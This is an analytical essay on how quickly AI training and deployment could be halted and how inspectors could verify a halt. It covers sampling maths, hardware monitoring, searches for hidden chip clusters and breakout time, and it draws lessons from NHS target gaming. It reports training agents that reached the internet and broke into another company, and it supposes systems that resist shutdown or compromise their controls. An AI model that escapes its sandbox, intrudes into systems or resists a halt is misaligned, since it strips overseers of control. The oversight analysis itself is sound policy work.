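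Where the harm is mainly financial, a regulator could also weigh it against the cost of speed. Suppose the ability to stop within T hours costs k/T dollars a year, so that halving the time doubles the cost. If there are n emergencies a year and each does h dollars of harm per hour, the total cost is k/T + nhT, which is lowest when

T = √(k ÷ nh).

As an invented example, suppose that maintaining the ability to stop within an hour costs $1 million a year, an emergency happens once in ten years, and each hour of delay does $100 million of harm. The best target is then about 19 minutes, or a little over three hours if the harm is only $1 million an hour. Because the formula takes a square root, a regulator who is wrong about the harm by a factor of 100 will be wrong about the target by only a factor of ten. The formula fails when the harm grows quickly or can't be reversed, which are the cases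 that worry MIRI most.

### Why one target won't do for training and use

A deployed model can do harm with every answer, so stopping it sooner can prevent more harm. Engineers have no unfinished work to save, and the main reason for delay is that customers depend on the model. By contrast, a training run in which a model only learns to predict text affects nobody outside the lab until someone uses the result, and one more hour adds only about 0.14% to the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Allowing an hour or two to save the run and stop it cleanly would usually be reasonable.

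Commercial pressure also differs. Besides the commercial costs that Vermeer of RAND described, *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for withdrawing frontier models after release, identifies harm to users and to the developer's reputation. Customers notice a withdrawal at once but may not notice a pause in training for months. A developer may therefore resist cutting off customers more strongly than pausing training, even though the cut-off is easier to carry out.

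The September incident doesn't fit this division, because the agent that reached the internet was part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by having it attempt tasks, often with tools, so the model is already acting while it learns. A two-hour allowance for training would have given that agent nearly as much time as it actually had. The tighter target should apply to any model that can affect something outside its own computer, including one still in training.

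A regulator might begin with targets of ten minutes to disconnect a model from tools and outside networks, an hour to end customer access and internal use, and two hours to stop training. The ten-minute target is based on the copying time, and the two-hour target on the treaty limit after setting aside five hours for detection and decision. The one-hour target has a weaker basis. It is much longer than the software should need and much shorter than Anthropic took in June. Drills would soon show whether it is too long.

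## Defining and measuring time-to-verify

A developer that stops training within two hours knows it has stopped, but a rival government has only the developer's word. Time-to-verify ends when an outside party states, with a given confidence, that a given share of the covered activity has stopped. The parties to the halt have to agree on both numbers beforehand. Two observers could agree on when inspectors reached "95% confidence that at least 95% of the declared sites have stopped", but they could disagree about when the inspectors were "satisfied". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives 90% as an example of a confidence level that might be enough.

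### Three questions, one end point

A government that calls a halt "verified" could mean that the declared sites stopped, that they are still stopped, or that nobody is doing the same work on undeclared computers.

A published time-to-verify should cover only the check on whether the declared sites stopped, because only that check has a definite end. Inspectors can announce a result once they have visited enough of the sites. Continued compliance and hidden computing need separate figures. A site inspected on Monday can restart on Tuesday, so the useful figure for continued compliance is the age of the latest check. A search for hidden computing also has no definite end. Each month without a discovery raises confidence a little, and the searchers can only report something like "we would probably have found any cluster of more than 10,000 chips by now".

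Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, similarly separate declared uses that are false or forbidden, undeclared uses of known data centres, and hidden data centres. Inspectors can check for all three at once, so the total time is that of the slowest check. Overall confidence is roughly that of the weakest check, because a cheater will choose the route with the lowest risk of being caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a declared site that kept running but only a 20% chance of catching a hidden one, a government planning to cheat would face a risk of about 20%.

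### The methods and their speeds

Every method has a preparation time and an answer time. Time-to-verify includes only the answer time, so governments have to finish preparing before the emergency. The answer times given in minutes below are rough estimates based on how such equipment works.

| Method | Available | Time to an answer once in place |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters for a whole site | Now | Minutes |
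| Power sensors and network taps close to the chips | Months to years | Minutes to hours |
| On-site inspectors | Now, if governments allow access | About a day per site, plus travel |
| Chip inventories | Now, but incomplete | Days to two years |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | Two to five years for secure versions | Minutes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Now | Unpredictable |
| Intelligence gathering | Now | Unpredictable |

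*Power readings* work best when the order is to shut down everything. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of AI computing power, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts. A fall from 70 megawatts to almost nothing is hard to fake if the inspectors control the meter and have checked for generators. If 5% of the chips kept running, they would draw 3.5 megawatts, which an operator could try to pass off as power for pumps, lights and ordinary servers.

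Power readings are much less useful when the order bans training but lets existing models keep serving customers, because inspectors then have to know what the chips are doing. A fairly simple remedy is to connect the chips with slower cables. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training needs far faster connections than running a finished model, so the chips could then do only the permitted work. If inspectors can't tell whether a site's chips are training a model or running one, the treaty they propose requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

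More precise methods compare what a developer says it computed with what its chips did. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a scheme that would work roughly as follows:

1. As the chips work, trusted hardware produces short codes that fix the data and programs in use without revealing them.
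2. The developer later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, so the developer can't substitute a harmless program afterwards.
4. They test the data against the rules and release only the result.

The codes could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, saying close monitoring might need a device for every chip, or millions in total, and the strongest network taps would require manufacturers to redesign nearby hardware. They also doubt that existing chips would resist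 a determined government, since researchers with small budgets have broken similar security features. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Interviews and whistleblower schemes* need little technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. For a hand-picked team of 20, the chance would be only 18%. Such small teams will become more practical as AI does more of the engineering. Harack and colleagues think that governments could set up these schemes fairly quickly but shouldn't rely on them alone.

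National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But nobody can promise that an agency will find something by a given date.

### Two hundred sites and ten teams

Suppose a country declares 200 data centres and reports that all have stopped, but ten are still running. Inspectors choose 51 sites at random. The chance that all ten running sites are among the 149 they don't visit is

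(149 ÷ 200) × (148 ÷ 199) × … × (140 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.049.

If ten sites are still running, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Ten teams that each visit one site a day need six days to finish the inspections. If they find no running sites, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than ten are running, so more than 95% have stopped.

A stricter claim takes much longer.

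| Number of running sites to rule out | Random visits needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Days with ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 27 | 3 |
| 10 or more | 51 | 6 |
| 2 or more | 155 | 16 |
| Even 1 | 190 | 19 |

If only one site is cheating, 51 visits have about a 26% chance of finding it. Random sampling is a good way to show that most sites have stopped, but not that all of them have.

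These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a running site. If they recognise one 90% of the time, ruling out ten running sites takes 57 visits, which still fits into six days. But a single cheating site would escape notice 10% of the time even if inspectors visited all 200, so one round of visits could not give 95% confidence that every site had stopped.

Inspectors can usually find a violation faster than they can rule one out. If ten sites are running, they find the first on average at about the 18th visit, on the second day. Clearing an honest country takes the full six days.

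Sites also differ in size. If the 20 largest sites held 80% of the chips, ten teams could check those sites in two days and then sample the rest. Inspectors should publish the share of chips they have checked as well as the share of sites.

Travel could easily take longer than the visit. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. As with chemical inspections, that limit doesn't include time for visas and flights. Having inspectors live near the largest sites would save far more time than speeding up procedures at the gate.

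### Keeping the sites stopped

Inspectors have to leave equipment behind to detect changes at a site after they go. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. Similar equipment could show whether someone had reconnected the power at a data centre or removed chips.

The checks have to be more frequent than nuclear ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach their treaty's prohibited level of training, 10²⁴ FLOP, in 1.2 days, and that 100,000 could reach it in under three hours. They assume that each chip does two and a half times as much useful work as in the earlier seven-hour example. Daily visits to a site with 100,000 chips would therefore be too infrequent, even though they would be 30 times as frequent as the IAEA's one-month goal requires. Sites of that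 size need sensors that raise an alarm automatically, or inspectors present at all times.

### Finding computers that nobody declared

To find undeclared clusters, authorities would compare sales records with the chips they can see, question suppliers and builders, and look for unusual heat and electricity use. Scher and colleagues give a timetable for this work that starts with the largest clusters.

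| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Authorities should have found it by | Time for the smallest in the group to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Under 3 hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

Each deadline is just early enough to find the smallest cluster in its group before it crosses the limit, but too late for the largest. A hidden cluster of 9,000 chips would cross the limit in about 31 hours, while the authorities would have until day ten to find it. However, governments would start looking before the treaty took effect and should already know about most clusters of more than 1,000 chips. The treaty text also requires countries to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s within 120 days, though the timetable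 allows two years to find the smallest.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing a pause or verifying a treaty. They conclude that clusters smaller than roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents would probably go undetected even if nobody tried to hide them, and that concealment may raise that figure. A pause would then be enforceable only while a dangerous training run needed more chips than that. If the danger starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, 10,000 chips would need about 117 days to reach it, which gives investigators some time to search. If it starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, they have little more than a day. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so a hidden cluster of this size is quite possible.

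When a government suspects a particular building, the treaty would let it request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval. During the wait, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. This improves on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which doesn't let inspectors search people.

Under the draft AI treaty, approving an inspection requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires a three-quarters majority to stop an inspection, a much better rule for keeping time-to-verify short. The draft AI treaty also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country unless the council changes the number.

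### Are inspectors enough?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments don't need new technology for a slowdown. They propose "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which the US and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's AI companies. Inspectors could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could use AI agents to search the records for suspicious activity. Choussat and Khoja think a large unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide from the inspectors as a plane taking off is from an air-traffic controller.

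Harack and colleagues, by contrast, judge that rules about computing in data centres aren't verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. For agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, which resemble a halt most closely, they answer only "maybe", even after five years.

Much of this disagreement concerns secrecy. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a pessimistic scenario in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and governments need to verify even military and intelligence uses without exposing secrets. Choussat and Khoja would let the inspectors see the secrets. They argue that this reveals less than it seems to, because staff change jobs and spies can steal from AI companies anyway. They may be right about commercial laboratories, but it is hard to imagine either government giving its rival's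 inspectors the same access to an intelligence agency's computers.

Inspectors would also depend on records that belong to the company they are inspecting. Even if inspectors have read-only access, the company or its government could change a log before they see it. Detecting a false log would require an independent check, such as comparing the declared work with the electricity used. Honest records can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI had full access to its own systems in July and still took about ten days to understand that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, although a frontier training run is much larger and easier to notice than that break-in.

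Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads by hand. A switched-off chip is comparable, because an inspector can see that it has no power, but a chip doing forbidden work looks the same as one doing permitted work. Inspectors with meters could already verify a complete shutdown of declared sites. They could probably also verify a ban on training at commercial laboratories for a while, if both governments accepted the exposure. Hidden and military computing will remain the weak points until the technology improves, and perhaps afterwards.

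### When the whole chain is fast enough

A halt is fast enough if

detection time + decision time + time-to-halt + time-to-verify < the time before the danger becomes irreversible.

Suppose investigators find a forbidden project after ten days, a government takes one day to decide, the operators take two hours to stop, and inspectors need six days to check that they have stopped. The total is about 17 days, which is adequate for a project that needed 117 days to succeed but too slow for one that needed 12.

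The total should include verification time because inspectors may find a site still running. If they find one on the sixth day, someone has to stop it and check again. A second stop and another six days of checking would bring the total to about 23 days, so the parties should allow time for at least one failure.

A partial halt can also give inspectors more time, though not always enough. Suppose the 200 sites in the sampling example hold 500 chips each and ten sites keep running. If those ten sites could work together on one model, their 5,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just under six days, as in the earlier example of a 95% halt. The inspectors would finish on the sixth day, at about the same time as the forbidden run. They would probably have found a running site by then, but a schedule that depends on being lucky enough to find one early isn't adequate.

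### A breakout time for AI

A September 2026 proposal, published ahead of an expected summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, starts from the time available, borrowing the idea of breakout time from the Iran nuclear deal. Governments would limit AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to go from the permitted level to a gravely dangerous one. The dangerous level would be AI that can either improve itself without human help or carry out biological attacks on people.

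Governments could lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips any one organisation may hold, or by lowering the capability of the best permitted model. They could loosen one limit if they tightened the other, for example by allowing twice as many chips but a weaker model. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the overseers would tighten the limits. The author also favours destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6.

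The margin is there because the estimate could be badly wrong. A pause with an estimated breakout time of three years might really provide one year, which the author considers roughly the minimum time slow institutions need to react. If the estimate were one year, the real figure might be four months.

AI that speeds up its own development could use up much of that margin. Suppose the remaining work would take three years at today's pace. If AI assistance smoothly doubles the pace every year, the work takes about 19 months, and if the pace doubles every six months, it takes about 14 months. Both are longer than one year, so the margin is reasonable for acceleration of this kind.

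Better algorithms also shorten the breakout time while the agreement is in force. If computing limits a hidden project, and the amount needed falls to a third each year (the low estimate that Barnett cites), a three-year breakout time shrinks to one year after the first year and to four months after the second. Scher and colleagues cite research that credits a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing. Another invention of that size would cut three years to five months at once. A ban on such research would slow these gains, but verifying the ban is harder than counting chips.

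The target is also difficult to reach under the author's own estimates, in which self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace and the best openly available models are six to eight months behind the leaders. Because nobody can recall the open models, destroying every closed model would add at most about eight months, for a total of between one and a half and just under three years. Reaching three years would also require strict limits on chips and proof, which nobody can currently provide, that no government had kept a secret copy of the destroyed weights.

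The Iran estimate was disputed too, but both sides could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, whereas AI has no agreed unit for measuring how far a country is from building a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues think that scrapping existing chips and their supply chain might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, because a country would have to rebuild an industry where others could see it. They chose instead to keep the chips, so that people could go on using existing AI, and to rely on faster detection.

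The breakout-time proposal is more useful for testing a plan than for setting a number in a treaty. Negotiators could ask whether their halt would still work if the true breakout time were a third of their estimate. If they estimated three years and the true figure were one, six-day inspections of declared sites would still finish well in time, but a two-year search for small hidden clusters would finish a year too late.

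## What the measures would miss

The most serious thing the two measures would miss is probably delay before the order to halt, because time-to-halt starts only when the order arrives. A developer that can stop within two hours, and inspectors who can confirm it within six days, are little help if the order comes three weeks late. Something like this happened at OpenAI. If its alert of 27 June was adequate evidence of danger, 22 days passed before the company began stopping its test runs, and being able to stop them faster would have saved a few hours at most.

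### Nobody gives the order

Officials may not agree on what they are seeing. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons a government might have to cut the power: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI system has compromised the controls, and "no one can agree quickly enough" that the system has escaped its controls. The triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act leave plenty of room for disagreement, since two officials could read the same logs and differ over whether a model had "concealed" something.

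Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall that people would have to decide when a shutdown is warranted, possibly before they had all the information. How sure they should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If waiting in a real emergency does H dollars of harm and a needless halt costs C dollars, an official who cared only about the total should order the halt once the probability of real danger exceeds

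C ÷ (C + H).

If waiting would cost $10 billion when the danger is real, and a needless halt would cost $1 billion, a halt is justified once the probability of danger passes about 9%. But an official who expects to lose their job over either mistake will treat the two as equally bad, and wait until the danger is more likely than not. The time it takes for the evidence to raise the probability from 9% to 50% is decision time, which better shutdown software won't shorten.

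Voters might be more forgiving than officials fear. In a September 2026 poll cited by Frazier, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half said that development should be paused. But people who support a pause in general might still object to suddenly losing a tool they need.

Disputes over authority could add more delay. Colgan and colleagues say that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision, but who should decide isn't settled either. The federal bill would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, California's recommendations would give it to the state, and the only order so far came from the Commerce Department. A developer that received conflicting instructions would need time to work out which to obey.

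Governments and companies can settle some of this beforehand. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". They can also automate the decision to stop. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios, and Nitzberg suggests chip authorisations that expire every minute. His scheme would almost eliminate the wait for that decision, but a broken network link would also halt the chips.

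Automatic halts make false alarms matter more. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years and a false alarm triggers a halt once a year. Ten of every eleven halts would be mistakes. If each took 18 days to reverse, as the June controls did, the models would be off unnecessarily for 180 days per decade. If reversal took one day, the total would be ten days.

### Can a tabletop exercise time a decision?

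In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and talk through an invented crisis. Rich Girven of the RAND Corporation reports that its team ran 52 of these exercises in a year, using nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). One scenario comes close to a halt. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

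These sessions measure response time poorly. Each lasts two hours, so a group that would have argued until the next morning can only be recorded as taking "more than two hours". The players are already in the room when the crisis starts, so the sessions leave out the time needed to find them. The players also lose nothing by ordering a needless shutdown.

The scenario influences how quickly people want to act. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who believed the first country to build general AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. An organiser could probably get a faster decision just by rewriting the briefing.

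Exercises are better at showing where a decision gets stuck. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members, so that people close to the real job could discover what they didn't know. An exercise described in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, a more realistic start than an obvious attack. By contrast, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, describes war games at leading AI companies that rehearse the political reaction after a disaster.

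A timed version would begin with an unexpected call to the real duty officer and continue until someone with authority signed a practice order or refused to. Some of the scenarios should be false alarms, so that no one can get a perfect score by always ordering a halt. This would measure notification and issuing time fairly well, but it would probably underestimate deliberation time, because signing a practice order has no real consequences for the signer.

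### Activity the order doesn't reach

Every site that receives a halt order can stop quickly while a dangerous system keeps running elsewhere. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and an operator with a stolen copy won't respond to the regulator. A system might also resist being stopped, which a drill with a cooperative system wouldn't reveal.

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody knows the total number of chips. Suppose a country has two million declared chips and investigators think it is hiding between 100,000 and one million more. An order that reaches every declared chip then covers between 67% and 95% of the total. Coverage should be reported as that range, since counting only declared chips would put it at 100%. Undeclared chips distort this measure just as undetected outbreaks distort 7-1-7 scores.

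The measures would also miss models in other countries. Hale notes that a British kill switch wouldn't stop American models. An agreement between the leading countries would close much of this gap, but perhaps not for long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a coverage figure from last year could be badly out of date.

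Stopping an AI system also doesn't undo what it has already done. In Colgan and colleagues' example, each of the hundreds of organisations that the agent broke into would still have to find and revoke the credentials it created, in case another copy or a human criminal used them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats failing to intervene and failing to recover as separate steps towards a catastrophe, and a halt measure covers only the first.

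The LessWrong post *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington that combined several of these problems. The simulated AI went conspicuously rogue and the players shut it down internationally, but this took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players judged that they had lost. A very short time-to-halt at each data centre wouldn't have changed the result, although the months came from the game's assumptions and aren't a measurement.

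Partial coverage can still be useful. Frontier training needs so many chips that an order reaching the largest sites would stop most of it, even if thousands of small machines kept running older models. Vermeer of RAND told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

### Twenty successes in twenty drills

If a developer passes 20 independent drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, as with 20 contact tests, because (1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes 59 successes in a row, or almost 15 years of quarterly drills. One failure in 20 drills raises the limit from 14% to about 22%.

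The 14% is a cautious limit, not a best guess. After 20 successes, someone who initially thought every failure rate was equally likely would put the chance of failing the next drill at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. But the cautious figure still matters for a switch that might have to work only once.

Pooling drills across developers gives a larger sample but can hide a weak developer. If five developers pass four drills each, their average failure rate is probably below 14%, but a developer that fails half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four of its drills. Developers also keep changing their software, so a drill from two years ago may have tested a system that no longer exists.

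Participants cooperate in drills, so running more drills won't show how many would resist a real order. Suppose 98% of drills succeed, but one developer in four would fight a real order in court. At most 74% of real halts would then succeed on time (0.98 × 0.75), while the success rate in drills would stay at 98%.

A few drills may provide little evidence of how reliable the switch is, but they can be very useful for finding faults to repair. A fault that always disables the switch shows up the first time someone tries it. OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September, and a drill the week before might have revealed the problem while no agent was online.

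### What English health targets did

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has far more data on what happens when managers' jobs depend on meeting a time limit. From 2001 to 2005 the government rated each NHS trust (a local NHS organisation) from zero to three stars, and chief executives whose trusts missed key targets risked being fired. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and emergency departments had to deal with nearly all patients within four hours.

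Reported times improved a great deal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, found that among 17 ambulance trusts with comparable data, one met the eight-minute target in the year to March 2000 and 14 met it five years later. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

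Some of the ambulance times were false. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that inspectors plotted the response times and found a sharp spike at eight minutes in some trusts. They used the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should take between eight and nine, and often found far fewer. Staff had "corrected" late responses in about a third of trusts. These corrections added at most 6% to a trust's performance, compared with total gains of up to 20%, so they don't explain most of the improvement.

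The definitions were a bigger weakness. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold between trusts, and a trust could meet the target more easily by putting a slow call in a less urgent class. An audit in 2006 found inaccurate times at six of 31 trusts. Some had started the clock late, and others had changed a call's urgency after the ambulance arrived. After a halt drill, a developer could likewise decide that a job which kept running wasn't "covered".

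Bevan and Hood (2006) report that some hospitals with a four-hour target for emergency patients kept them waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Officials reported that 96% of patients were seen within the limit in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that they had been. An official responsible for halting an AI could similarly phone the developer and send the order only once its engineers were ready, which would shorten the measured time-to-halt without making the country safer.

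Targets also improved some things that are harder to fake. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but no such regime. The English targets cut average waits for planned hospital treatment by 13 days. Managers had removed or suspended some patients from the lists, but the researchers saw no sign of worse care. Their companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data.

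Other researchers disagree about the side effects. Graham Cookson's study, summarised by the Office of Health Economics (OHE), found that shortening waits worsened other measures, such as how many patients had to return to hospital. The protocol *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* adds that national averages may not reveal gaming, because each hospital does it differently.

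*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) probably provides the strongest evidence in favour of the targets. They found that the four-hour limit shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14%, although doctors also admitted more patients and treated them more intensively. The fall in deaths is harder to explain by manipulated records than an improvement in recorded times would be, because managers can relabel a late ambulance much more easily than a death.

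The English targets made services faster and some of the figures less trustworthy. A halt target might well do both, and false figures would be harder to detect. The inspectors had enough calls to see a spike at eight minutes, but if 20 drills all finished just under an hour, that could result from either cheating or good planning.

### A fast halt can still be a bad one

A strict time limit also encourages cutting off everyone, because that is faster than finding the right accounts. The June order had that effect even without a time target. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, and McEachran expects a shutdown to disrupt daily operations around the world.

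Regulators could measure overreach with a precision score, the share of disconnected accounts that the order was meant to reach. If an order aimed at 1,000 accounts takes a million offline, including all 1,000 targets, its coverage is 100% and its precision is 0.1%. But a precision score counts every account equally, even though cutting off a hospital matters more than cutting off a thousand people drafting emails.

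A switch that can disconnect a dangerous model in ten minutes can disconnect a useful one by mistake just as fast. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that the switch is worse than the danger, and they dismiss the rogue-AI scenarios behind the federal bill as science fiction that makes for bad policy. That goes too far, given that OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July.

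How long a halt lasts can matter far more than how fast it starts. A halt that takes a day to start and lasts a year prevents about 17 times as much activity as one that starts in ten minutes and collapses after three weeks. Regulators should therefore record how long each halt lasts, measured as the time until more than the permitted share of activity has restarted.

Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends that an agreement limiting AI run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on how fast someone could build a frontier data centre.

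Developers who know when the limits are due to lapse can spend the time preparing to resume. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting any exit condition, whatever its purpose, much as English hospitals did with their waiting-time targets. A sensible compromise for an emergency order might be a short fixed term that officials can renew, with a published test for lifting the order sooner.

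### What better tests would fix

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| No-notice tests | Extra staff and special preparation on drill days | Refusal to obey a real order |
| Outside timekeepers | Late starts, edited times, jobs relabelled afterwards | Delays before the order |
| Accuracy scored with speed | Hasty or needlessly broad shutdowns | Disagreement about whether the danger is real |
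| Coverage published beside every time | Fast results from a small share of the chips | Chips that nobody knows about |
| Results used mainly for repair | Hidden failures | Weak pressure on poor performers |

Surprise is the easiest of these to justify. Surveys of English doctors found that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. The hospitals could do this only because they knew the dates, so Bevan and Hood recommend making assessment less predictable. A surprise two-hour stop of a run on 100,000 chips would cost about $750,000 at $3 per chip-hour, including the lost work. A 29-day run would cost roughly $209 million at the same price, so each stop would add less than half a percent, and a developer could afford one or two per run. Surprise tests of customer access would have to be narrower, since customers haven't agreed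 to take part.

Outside timekeepers would deal with most of the English abuses. Much of the NHS data came from the organisations being rated, and spot checks of waiting-time records at 41 trusts in 2002 found errors at 19. Criticism alone wasn't enough. Inspectors had already named the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders when its control room altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls in 2005–06. For an AI halt, the timekeeper should receive the computer logs directly and hold a list of covered jobs that was fixed before the drill. The timekeeper should also record the first informal contact between officials and the developer, so that a warning call can't hide part of the delay.

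Organisers could score accuracy by mixing genuine practice orders with forged ones and with orders that name only a few accounts. The developer would have to reject the forgeries and cut off the right customers within the time limit. Coverage should appear beside each recorded time as a range, with the date of the estimate, because a single percentage would hide how little anyone knows about undeclared chips.

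The hardest choice is whether to use the results for repair or for blame. Bevan and Hamblin argue that targets work only when failure damages reputations. Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance target as England but no star ratings. Its performance stayed below 60%, and the government responded by lowering the target to 65% and then 60%. Bevan and Hamblin also cite an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals, in which those named in a public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than those that received their results privately.

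Hamblin later put more emphasis on trust. In *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) suggest that central agencies, local providers and patients may do better by agreeing on how to meet national goals. They were responding to Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), whose *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* studied four organisations. New Zealand wanted 95% of emergency patients to leave the department within six hours. The target carried no formal sanctions, according to *New Zealand's emergency department target*, but ministers applied considerable pressure and hospitals still gamed the figures. Dropping the fines may therefore not be enough to get honest records.

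A regulator should penalize and publicize false logs, refused drills and known faults that developers don't repair, but a slow time in a drill should lead only to a repair plan and another test. Officials who order a halt need similar protection. If an inquiry ends the career of the first official to order a halt on reasonable evidence that turns out to be wrong, the next one will wait longer.
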